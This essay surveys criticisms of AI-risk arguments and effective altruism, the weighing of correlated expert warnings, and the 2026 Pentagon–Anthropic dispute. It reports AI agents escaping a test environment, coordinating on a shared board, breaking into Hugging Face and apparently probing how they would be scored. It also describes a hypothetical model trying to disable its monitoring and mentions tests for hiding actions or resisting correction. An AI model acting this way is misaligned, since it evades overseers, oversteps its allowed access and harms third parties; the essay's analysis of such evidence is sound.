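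AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, objects on more philosophical grounds. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but distrust the way longtermists calculate them. They object that if endless future generations are counted, their interests will outweigh any violation of the rights of people alive today. They also suspect that such calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. They argue that rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against the next global threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI with the wrong goals, though longtermists pay it far less attention.

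The objection is a good one against strict longtermism, but it has less force against Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis, which does not depend on counting benefits to future generations. Loi and colleagues also object that the probability of extinction is only a collection of personal judgements. This objection applies equally to both calculations.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru has also tried to explain why so many people wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas they regard as one bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism (improving human beings with technology), extropianism (a libertarian version of it), singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (spreading minds through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their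 paper came out in April 2024, in the same special issue of First Monday as Ahmed's study.

According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that "the normative framework that motivates much of" the goal of building AGI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think eugenicist attitudes such as racism and contempt for disabled people survive among people trying to build AGI. They also think talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps AGI companies avoid responsibility for harming marginalised groups.

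Their evidence is mostly about shared people, money and ideas. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people have more children, though he did not expect them to matter much. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

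These connections are real and matter to the history of the AI companies, but they may not make seven movements into one. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is of little use to an official working on AI policy, because it covers Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid AGI, as well as people who want AGI as soon as possible and GiveWell donors who buy malaria nets and have no opinion about it. Globaia, a website that presents the TESCREAL paper's argument to a general audience, cautions that not everyone linked to these ideologies believes all of them, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to them. That is fair to the individuals, but if people can belong to the bundle without knowing it or believing its doctrines, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

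Where an idea came from is poor evidence of whether it is true. Turing and Wiener worried about losing control of machines before anyone had organised a transhumanist movement, and officials would still have to assess their reasoning even if every later advocate had bad motives.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it is supposed to do. If a system is meant to do everything, nobody can say in advance what to test it on, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. Many people in AI safety would accept most of that reasoning. Gebru and Yudkowsky, who agree on very little, both think that companies should not be building AGI.

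### Ideas of intelligence, and forecasts nobody can test

Häggström thinks the dispute over attention largely depends on whether the danger is real. If existential risk from AI is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, any time spent on it is wasted.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most eminent scientist to reject the case for AI risk. He argues that language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. In 2022 he told an interviewer that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly, so his example was bad, but he may still be right that today's methods will stall.

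LeCun also argues that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate, and that a clever machine would seek power only if someone designed it to. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in September 2026, when he turned down a public debate with Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and published an open letter to him instead. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, Pinker thinks that stories such as the one about an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He also thinks they assume a machine that pursues one goal and ignores everything else.

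This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the machine have a goal it could not achieve if someone switched it off. His reasoning alone can't settle the better question of whether real systems pursue goals so single-mindedly.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, objects that a truly intelligent system would understand what people value. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe that a superintelligence "wouldn't care about our values", such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong. Häggström, answering philosophers who make a similar argument, says they confuse facts with values. A machine could know exactly what people think about killing and still have no goal that gives it a reason to care.

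Today's chatbots give Mitchell some support, since they understand without being told that a request for paperclips is not a request to kill people. But a system that understands an instruction may still not follow it. The attempted deception that Hinton described in the Hugging Face incident weakens the claim that machines have no reason to act against their makers' wishes. It doesn't show that machines want to rule anyone, and one incident can't show how common such behaviour will be in more capable systems.

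Pinker's other main objection is to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever philosophers think of the word. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper containing a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a person. The proof relied on the fact that things can be long without being tall, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a human. He also cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.

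Pinker concedes, according to IT之家, that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. By autumn 2026, Alexander could point to an unreleased OpenAI model said to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In November a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed that he and the company's chatbot Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that nobody had verified it.

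But he also argued that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, and the mathematical results do not affect that argument. A machine can write a proof without running an experiment, but it can find out what a new drug does to the liver only if somebody, or something, runs a trial, which takes time however clever the machine is. The need for experiments limits how fast an intelligence explosion could go, but it would not protect anyone from a system that could do harm through hacking and persuasion alone.

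In his Prospect essay, Ball thinks the AI industry has trained the public to assume that the people who build the technology know best. Reporters made that assumption when Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, would like many more kinds of expertise in the discussion. They have a point, because engineers learn a lot from building a model about what it can do, but almost nothing about how armies, courts or electricity companies would respond to it. But concern about AI also exists outside the companies. Bengio and Russell work at universities, and the median estimate of 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey came from published researchers across the whole field.

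Ball also calls AGI a scientifically meaningless grab-bag of abilities, and says the real successes have come from systems that do one thing very well, such as DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The second claim has dated quickly, since Claude is a general chatbot that its makers did not build for number theory. The vagueness of the term "AGI" is still a serious problem for anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive or wants to write it into law.

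Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI safety has no standard argument for critics to answer and that its predictions cannot be tested. All three used to work at Epoch AI, which has EA funding, so they know the field well. They now run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and would lose from a slowdown in AI development. One reader on the movement's forum replied that accepting only empirical evidence rules out other arguments in advance.

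The charge that the theory cannot be tested is correct about one part of it. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, good behaviour cannot prove the theory wrong. Researchers can test other parts by measuring whether models notice that they are in a test, hide what they are doing or resist correction, and some results from 2026 have been worrying. These tests do not measure the probability of extinction. Alexander put it at 20 per cent in June 2026, and no incident so far comes close to showing whether that figure is more accurate than the 0.1 per cent given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

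Price, a philosopher who helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, argues that the uncertainty should favour the people giving the warning. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on what is acceptable. He complains that *Nature*'s editors dismissed the concern without anything like the certainty that would require.

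Price's rule is a sound reason to investigate a danger. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on it, because the same budget is also needed for harms that are certain to happen. The rule also depends on the warning coming from competent people, and critics like Ball deny that AI researchers are competent to judge how civilisations end.

Pinker and Alexander agree more on practical measures than the tone of their exchange suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control. Alexander would go further and slow AI down by international agreement. An official could adopt all of Pinker's measures without deciding which of them is right about the risk of extinction.

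### Who gets to define safety

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had helped to run science policy in the Biden White House, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide for everyone which harms count and whose values an AI system should follow. Their argument is stronger for AI than for a field like epidemiology, where few people object when a small group of specialists defines the dangers of a pandemic. Aligning an AI system requires choosing whose values it will follow, and expertise in machine learning does not qualify a person to make that choice.

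Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review found that most published safety research is closer to ordinary engineering. They list the practical problems with tying AI safety to extinction. Researchers who work on safety for other reasons may feel unwelcome. The public may think the field has nothing to do with the systems they already use. And people who doubt the extinction argument may resist safety measures they would otherwise support. The reported revolt at NIST over Paul Christiano's appointment looks like an example of the last problem.

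Including American and European ethicists in the debate would still leave out most of the world. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither stories of catastrophe nor the usual lists of immediate harms describe the dangers to poorer countries well. Its examples include Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before language models existed.

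A narrow group can be right about a danger, though the movement's critics sometimes write as if it couldn't. The movement's narrowness affects which questions researchers ask. For example, existential-risk researchers could have studied in depth the chain from rights violations to collapse that Loi and colleagues describe, but they mostly haven't.

A few researchers have tried to connect present-day AI to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), written partly during an internship at an existential-risk organisation in Amsterdam, examines how present-day AI could make other disasters more likely without becoming superintelligent. Kasirzadeh has since distinguished a sudden AI takeover from an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse. On that view, work on disinformation or surveillance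 also addresses existential risk.

The technical problems that ethicists and safety engineers study also overlap. The face-analysis programs that Gebru and Buolamwini tested did worst on darker-skinned women, who were scarce in the data that developers commonly used. An ethicist would call this discrimination, while a safety engineer would call it a failure on unusual inputs, the kind of problem Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found the most papers about.

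*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) blames the continuing hostility on identity. It describes the row over the letter calling for a pause, which had more than 30,000 signatories, as a sign of a new conflict between people who worry about AI's existing effects and people who worry about its future power. Loi and colleagues go further, saying that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists use methods that will always rank extinction first. That seems too pessimistic, because many people who fear an AI catastrophe are not longtermists, and independent testing before release would help catch both biased and deceptive models.

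Many people outside the movement share its worry, including Hinton and Bengio. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Ball would probably interpret the warning as an executive boasting about his product, and it is better evidence of how far the idea has spread than of whether it is correct.

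Alex Turner's career fits neither camp. He wrote his doctoral thesis on how to stop AI systems from seeking power, worked at Russell's center in Berkeley, and was one of the highest-rated users of the rationalist forum LessWrong before he left. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner thinks alignment research is going better than expected but still puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four. He resigned from Google DeepMind over a more immediate concern, a Pentagon contract that he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

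## The objection that effective altruism is a lifestyle and a side issue

Pinker, LeCun and Mitchell all engage with the argument that AI could be dangerous. Other critics object instead to the people making it. They say effective altruism is a lifestyle, and so a side issue in any serious discussion of AI. This objection has two forms, which are easy to confuse but lead to almost opposite conclusions.

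The milder form of the objection holds that EA is a set of personal habits, such as giving away a tenth of one's income, avoiding meat, choosing a job by how much good it does and mixing with others who live the same way. On this view, the habits have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so scientists and ministers should leave the movement out of the debate and study the technology. The harsher form holds that fear of AI is itself one of these habits, which people pick up from their friends and outsiders can dismiss with the rest. Only the harsher form would defeat the case for AI risk if it succeeded.

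People who fear AI sometimes make a friendly version of the milder objection themselves. The forum post *going more meta on ea criticism* quotes Neel Nanda, who argued that a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime and a 0.1 per cent chance of one from biology are enough to justify what the movement recommends in practice. He called the usual introductory talk of longtermism and future generations "an unnecessary distraction".

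*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 student report in 34th Street Magazine, clearly states the harsher objection. A woman the magazine calls Alice, who had attended an EA-funded summer programme, said that extinction by AI "really scares very rich, white men" because "it's the only thing they have to fear". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* takes a similar view, describing a "secular cult" whose followers in AI stand out for their "apocalyptic prophecies". Alice was drawing on her own experience and Dossier is a partisan newsletter, so neither shows what scientists or government advisers think.

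Academic critics of the movement more often complain that it has too much influence, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a side issue. Gebru accuses it of steering AI research. The philosopher David Thorstad said on Pierson and Gibert's podcast, in the episode *David Thorstad*, that lobbying over extinction had provoked a backlash against all kinds of AI regulation, including rules on fraud and deepfake pornography.

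### How effective altruists live

In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes being given a pale grey shirt when he arrived at the movement's New York conference in October 2025. It had drawings of birds, captioned with the claims that the world is awful, that it is better than it once was, and that it can still be much better. He writes that hearing Singer's story of the drowning child is a turning point for many young members, though it wasn't one for him at first. He heard it from Zachary Robinson at a college near the farm where he was working, and afterwards he and his friends walked round the garden finding fault with it.

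Brian Berkey, now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, read Singer at 18 and was "gripped". He spent the rest of college eating cheap ramen and shaving as rarely as he could, to save money for strangers. According to 34th Street Magazine, he still prefers trains and buses when he pays for his own travel, and gives what he saves to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash. Thorstad, who has never been a member of the movement, said that many effective altruists give away 10, 50 or even 90 per cent of their income, and that he knows of leaders who have given a kidney to a stranger. In the movement's 2024 survey, about a quarter of respondents were vegan and another fifth were vegetarian.

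Many of the people who came to EA for AI live differently. 34th Street Magazine presents Berkey as part of an old guard and describes the now-dominant faction as more interested in AI than in frugality. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the same university hoping to join its EA club, he found nobody in the group chat. By 2024 the organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". Olvera writes that AI safety now has its own ways to train recruits, that many of them join because they care about AI rather than EA, and that it is becoming a separate movement in practice. Berkey thinks the change is bad for EA's image, since EA may end up with "a narrow circle of people" who think about AI killing everyone.

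A month-long bootcamp for online video makers broke even more sharply with the old habits. *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, published by Transformer, reports that nearly 60 of them moved in July 2026 into Lighthaven, a converted Berkeley hotel that rationalists use as a gathering place. They lived there free but had to post a short video every day or leave. Yudkowsky's institute partly funded the bootcamp, hoping to make AI safety more appealing to the public.

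But newcomers often keep the social side of the lifestyle. Samuel Ratnam, who became worried about AI after a high-school fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving, now does alignment research and lives in what he calls an "AI safety group house". Outsiders notice EA's giving and diet first, but an official can learn almost nothing from these about how a person came to fear AI, and rather more from the person's shared house, friends and employers.

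### The movement's replies

Shanil Wijesinghe, a conference participant who works at a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that EA is based on values, not identity, and that members can interpret those values differently and "have to embrace those differences". This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists all live and think alike. It doesn't show that the movement has anything to contribute on AI, because values help people judge how much a danger matters, but not how likely it is.

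Robinson's reply, that EA is not the same as AI safety, is more useful. If most of the movement's work has nothing to do with AI, fear of AI can hardly define it, and a person can reject either EA or AI safety without rejecting the other. He supports this by noting that global health has long received more money than AI, but that may not be true for much longer, because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is rising so fast.

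In drawing this distinction, Robinson also concedes most of the milder objection. If AI safety is a separate subject, its claims have to be judged without counting the movement's good works in their favor. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, claimed more for the movement, telling AFP that it is now so large that it is "actually really influencing the world". If he is right, it is reasonable to ask how it does so.

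### When the source of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists found better reasons, and the dream does nothing to refute them. A researcher may likewise have first heard about AI risk at a vegan lunch and still have good reasons for believing in it.

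The harsher objection commits this fallacy. It also fits the facts badly, since Pinker and LeCun are as well off as most people in the movement and neither is frightened of AI. Some critics of the movement also share its worry. *going more meta on ea criticism* points out that Kerry Vaughan, whose criticism it discusses, agrees with effective altruists that AI and biotechnology are dangerous.

On the last night of the programme, an instructor took Alice aside to argue that biology might explain why men do better in EA circles, and she ended up in tears. She had good reason to leave and to avoid people who treated her like that, but their behaviour has no bearing on what an AI system might do. Admirers can make a similar mistake if they trust someone's forecasts because that person gave a kidney to a stranger. The donor is unusually generous but may still be bad at forecasting.

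Thorstad shows how a critic can use the history without committing the fallacy. He thinks effective altruists greatly overestimate existential risk. He told Pierson and Gibert that longtermism has a "decent argument" behind it but also a sociological explanation, because it descends from transhumanism through Bostrom and the rationalists. He uses that history to explain why this community holds the idea now, but to show that the idea is mistaken, he argues about the size of the risk. Many of the movement's opponents in Washington do not make that kind of argument, and the Economist leader in the Hindustan Times complains that they "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball".

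Still, people can also be too quick to dismiss an objection as a genetic fallacy. The source of a belief becomes evidence when listeners have to rely on somebody's word. If an engineer publishes the calculation showing that a bridge will collapse, other engineers can check it, so it doesn't matter who employs her. But whether she sells bridges matters a good deal if she only asserts that the bridge will collapse, because listeners can't check her reasoning.

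A warning that someone would have given even if there were no danger is not evidence of either danger or safety. If an official thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent before she heard from effective altruists, and later decided to ignore everything they had told her, she should return to 1 per cent, not zero. By Nanda's reckoning, that would still be enough to act on.

A conflict of interest is the most familiar reason for discounting a warning. People usually have money in mind, but for many effective altruists the interest is at least partly social. If Ratnam decided that AI was safe, he would have to reconsider his work and perhaps where he lives. Some people criticize the movement despite such pressure. Thorstad became one of its best-known critics even though Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has ties to the movement, employed him on a contract that required him to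 spend half his time on longtermism. He remembers the building where he worked as full of effective altruists. Pierson and Gibert, who interviewed him about it, had started their podcast with an EA grant.

Selection is another reason that people in these groups agree. Alice's programme, the Atlas Fellowship, picked 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants in 2022, offered scholarships of up to $50,000 and had alignment researchers teach one of its classes. Evan Osgood came out of it convinced and now works on AI safety. Alice kept her distance afterwards, and Crystal Lin, who had co-led the EA club at the University of Toronto, resigned because she disliked how "instrumental" she felt. A journalist who visits such groups a few years later will meet people like Osgood. Their agreement partly reflects who stayed, even when the others left for reasons unconnected with AI.

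Some of this selection happens without anyone choosing applicants. In The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman suggests that a movement based on numbers appeals more to engineers and software developers than to humanities graduates. Engineers are also more likely to follow AI closely. Some would worry about AI and admire effective altruism even if neither had led to the other.

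Holden Karnofsky acknowledged the general problem long before the movement's critics in government raised it. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* quotes a 2016 essay in which he wrote that close relationships among people who work on the same cause bring a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". He thought the danger of echo chambers was worth accepting, because a funder seeking a rare, enormous success has to back ideas that most of the world ignores. His foundation was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. That policy is reasonable for a philanthropist, who can spread the risk across many grants. A minister who takes advice from the same people is not spreading risk in this way, and should allow for the bias that Karnofsky described.

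### Ten warnings or one

The most serious problem with testimony from a close community is that many voices may carry the evidence of only a few. Suppose an official begins by thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then consults an expert who is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. When the expert warns her, her odds double. If ten such experts have each reached their view independently, and all ten warn her, the odds double ten times:

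1/99 × 2^10 = 1,024/99, which is a probability of about 91 per cent

Now suppose that the first expert did the thinking and the other nine are repeating it. Nine of the warnings add nothing, and the odds double only once:

1/99 × 2 = 2/99, which is a probability of about 2 per cent

The official has heard the same ten warnings in both cases, but what she should believe depends on how many separate sources they came from.

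| Independent sources behind the ten warnings | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 91% |

Expert opinions are independent, in the strict sense used here, if someone who already knew whether the danger was real could not use one expert's opinion to help predict another's. Ten people who all learned the argument from Bostrom are not independent, because a mistake in his book could have misled all of them. They may still count as more than one source, since a reader who checks the argument, and would have rejected a bad one, adds some evidence of her own.

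Bengio's agreement adds a good deal by this standard, because he knew the argument for years and changed his mind only when he saw what the new models could do. The agreement of someone who absorbed the argument from a course adds less. Ratnam says the worksheets in his fellowship felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". But even Bengio and Hinton did not reach their views fully independently, since they were reacting to the same chatbots and Bengio found one of Hinton's arguments persuasive.

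The Lighthaven bootcamp is an extreme case. If everyone had lasted the month, the guests would have posted around 1,800 videos. They could choose any subject, but ten warnings about AI among those videos would have been much closer to one source than to ten. Likewise, an official who hears ten investors dismiss the danger after reading the same essay has heard one opinion.

A group's agreement is more valuable when its members also disagree openly. Hassan says that effective altruists hold "strong beliefs weakly" and will discuss any idea that comes with evidence. There is some sign of this on AI, since MacAskill publicly called Yudkowsky and Soares's book disappointing. Olvera, however, has had many conversations with people who put the chance of extinction above 50 per cent, and she suspects that more of them privately believe in a smaller chance and "convey certainty to spur action". This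 is one insider's impression, but if she is right, the group's testimony is worth less, because listeners cannot assume that these people believe the figures they give.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Readers need none of these discounts for a claim that other people can test. Suppose an evaluation group with EA funding reports that a model tried to disable its monitoring in 12 of 100 trials. A government institute with access to the model can run another 100. If the true rate is 12 per cent, the chance of seeing no attempts is 0.88^100, or about three in a million, so a rerun with none would mean that something was wrong with the first result or that the two tests differed. If the rerun finds 11, the evaluators' social ties no longer matter in judging the result.

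The evaluators' outlook can still influence which tests they choose, which results they publish and whether they describe a failure as an attempt to deceive. An outsider can check for much of this by asking for the full list of tests and the raw transcripts. Similarly, anyone can judge the design of RAND's experiment on planning biological attacks without knowing what the researchers believe about extinction.

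The findings of an incident report are harder to repeat, but there is more evidence to inspect. If AI agents break into a company's computers, both the developer and the victim should have logs, and investigators can compare them. Investigators can use the logs to establish what the agents did and in what order, but the logs are less useful for explaining why. An investigator's expectations are most likely to affect that explanation.

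The movement's old predictions can also be checked, because they were made in dated blog posts. The Economist leader credits effective altruists with repeatedly foreseeing AI's rapid progress, and notes that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios they blogged about years ago. A fair assessment would also count the scenarios that never happened.

Nobody can use repeated trials to test a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, such as Scott Alexander's 20 per cent. Listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgment, so it is reasonable to ask how the speaker arrived at the number, who chose the speaker to give advice, and what interests the speaker has.

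Such numbers also change as people pass them on. Hassan began to consider a career in AI safety partly because of a 2025 paper by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. According to 34th Street Magazine, sceptical superforecasters in the paper gave a 7.6 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would either wipe out more than half of humanity or push average happiness below four out of ten. Hassan retold this as a guessing game with a one in 13 chance that "I kill half of everybody". He left out the second outcome, in which most people might still be alive but miserable. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study had put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 far lower. An official who heard Hassan's version from ten students would still need to check the paper before treating it as evidence.

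## The Trump administration's case against effective altruism

In 2026 the Trump administration often responded to warnings about AI that it distrusted by attacking the people who gave them. "Effective altruism" became its term for what it disliked about those people.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. He has also called organisations with ties to EA a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI rules, AFP reports. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) quotes a December 2025 post by Sacks calling state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Sacks was a lead architect of the policy framework that the administration sent to Congress in March 2026, which asked for light regulation and for federal law to override state laws. This put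 him in conflict with any group that wanted strict state laws, whatever its philosophy.

Sacks's criticism of one target, Humans First, had some factual basis. The group campaigned for AI safety among conservatives, but staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded it, and Coefficient Giving has granted the center more than $12 million. In April 2026 The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, published these connections. Sacks shared the article and called the group "a censorship power play". The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* also traces Humans First to a project of the center. Conservatives who had thought the group was their own movement had some reason to feel misled.

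### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first developer of advanced AI to put its models on classified government networks. The department began using the company's chatbot, Claude, in March 2025. According to a court petition by Anthropic, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted six months later that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that work without human control.

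Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in late February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the Pentagon's top official for research and technology called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then announced on X that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

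Hegseth wrote in a statement that Anthropic had cloaked itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to force the military into submission. He added that the terms of service of its "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. He ordered military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic and gave the company up to six months to hand its work to another supplier, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) also reported. Members of the movement's forum reposted his statement in full under the title *Department of War*.

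Hegseth's main accusation was that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. This is a serious charge because voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a president. But it has nothing to do with effective altruism, since the same objection would apply to a supplier with religious scruples or cautious lawyers. The usual remedy is to buy from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon shortly afterwards.

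The two restrictions also don't look much like EA causes. Mass surveillance is a civil liberties issue, which AI ethicists raise more often than people who fear extinction do. On weapons, one forum member pointed out that Anthropic had said only that the technology was not reliable yet, and was not objecting in principle.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws against it.

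| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026: set the designation aside | 25 September 2026: upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, and Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith | No |
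| Anthropic's free-speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026, reprinted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva). Hegseth had used the word "arrogance" in the first sentence of his post. By attacking the company's attitude as well as its contract terms, he made it easier to argue that he was punishing its opinions.

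The appeals court found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product. The judges also noted that the Pentagon had pursued the relationship throughout the company's years of advocacy on AI safety. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but ruled that the law depends on what the company does, not why. On that reading, whether its leaders are effective altruists makes no legal difference.

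Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforces restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. The administration opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

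### From the Hugging Face incident to the White House memo

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to find out how the test would score them.

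About 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. They asked the government to slow the development of AI that automates AI research.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. His post drew more than 170 million views. Within days, two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced that they had also left, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Engels had gone to METR.

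On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. He committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly supported him.

Trump called in to a technology conference in Los Angeles on the phone of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told the audience that robots would not be taking over and that the whole thing was a hoax. On Truth Social, he put the fear of AI in the same category as his impeachments and the claims of Russian interference in his election, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

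Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* dates the turn against effective altruism to 15 September. Until then, the argument had been about AI. That day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research, told Fox News that the call to slow down came from a deeply rooted and rather dystopian ideology. His department posted the clip with a caption calling effective altruism a dangerous ideology. It later posted a picture of Trump saluting under the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", and promised in another post that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country".

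Axios obtained a memo by one of Trump's political advisers that was circulating in the White House. Peter Singer gives its title as roughly "Effective altruism: opposition research file". The adviser presents Singer as the movement's philosophical point of reference and lists his most controversial views on other subjects. According to Yáñez-Richards, of the Spanish news agency EFE, the memo describes the movement as catastrophist, globalist, sectarian and at odds with the administration's economic and nationalist agenda. AFP quoted the memo's charge that effective altruists prefer saving "shrimp over families".

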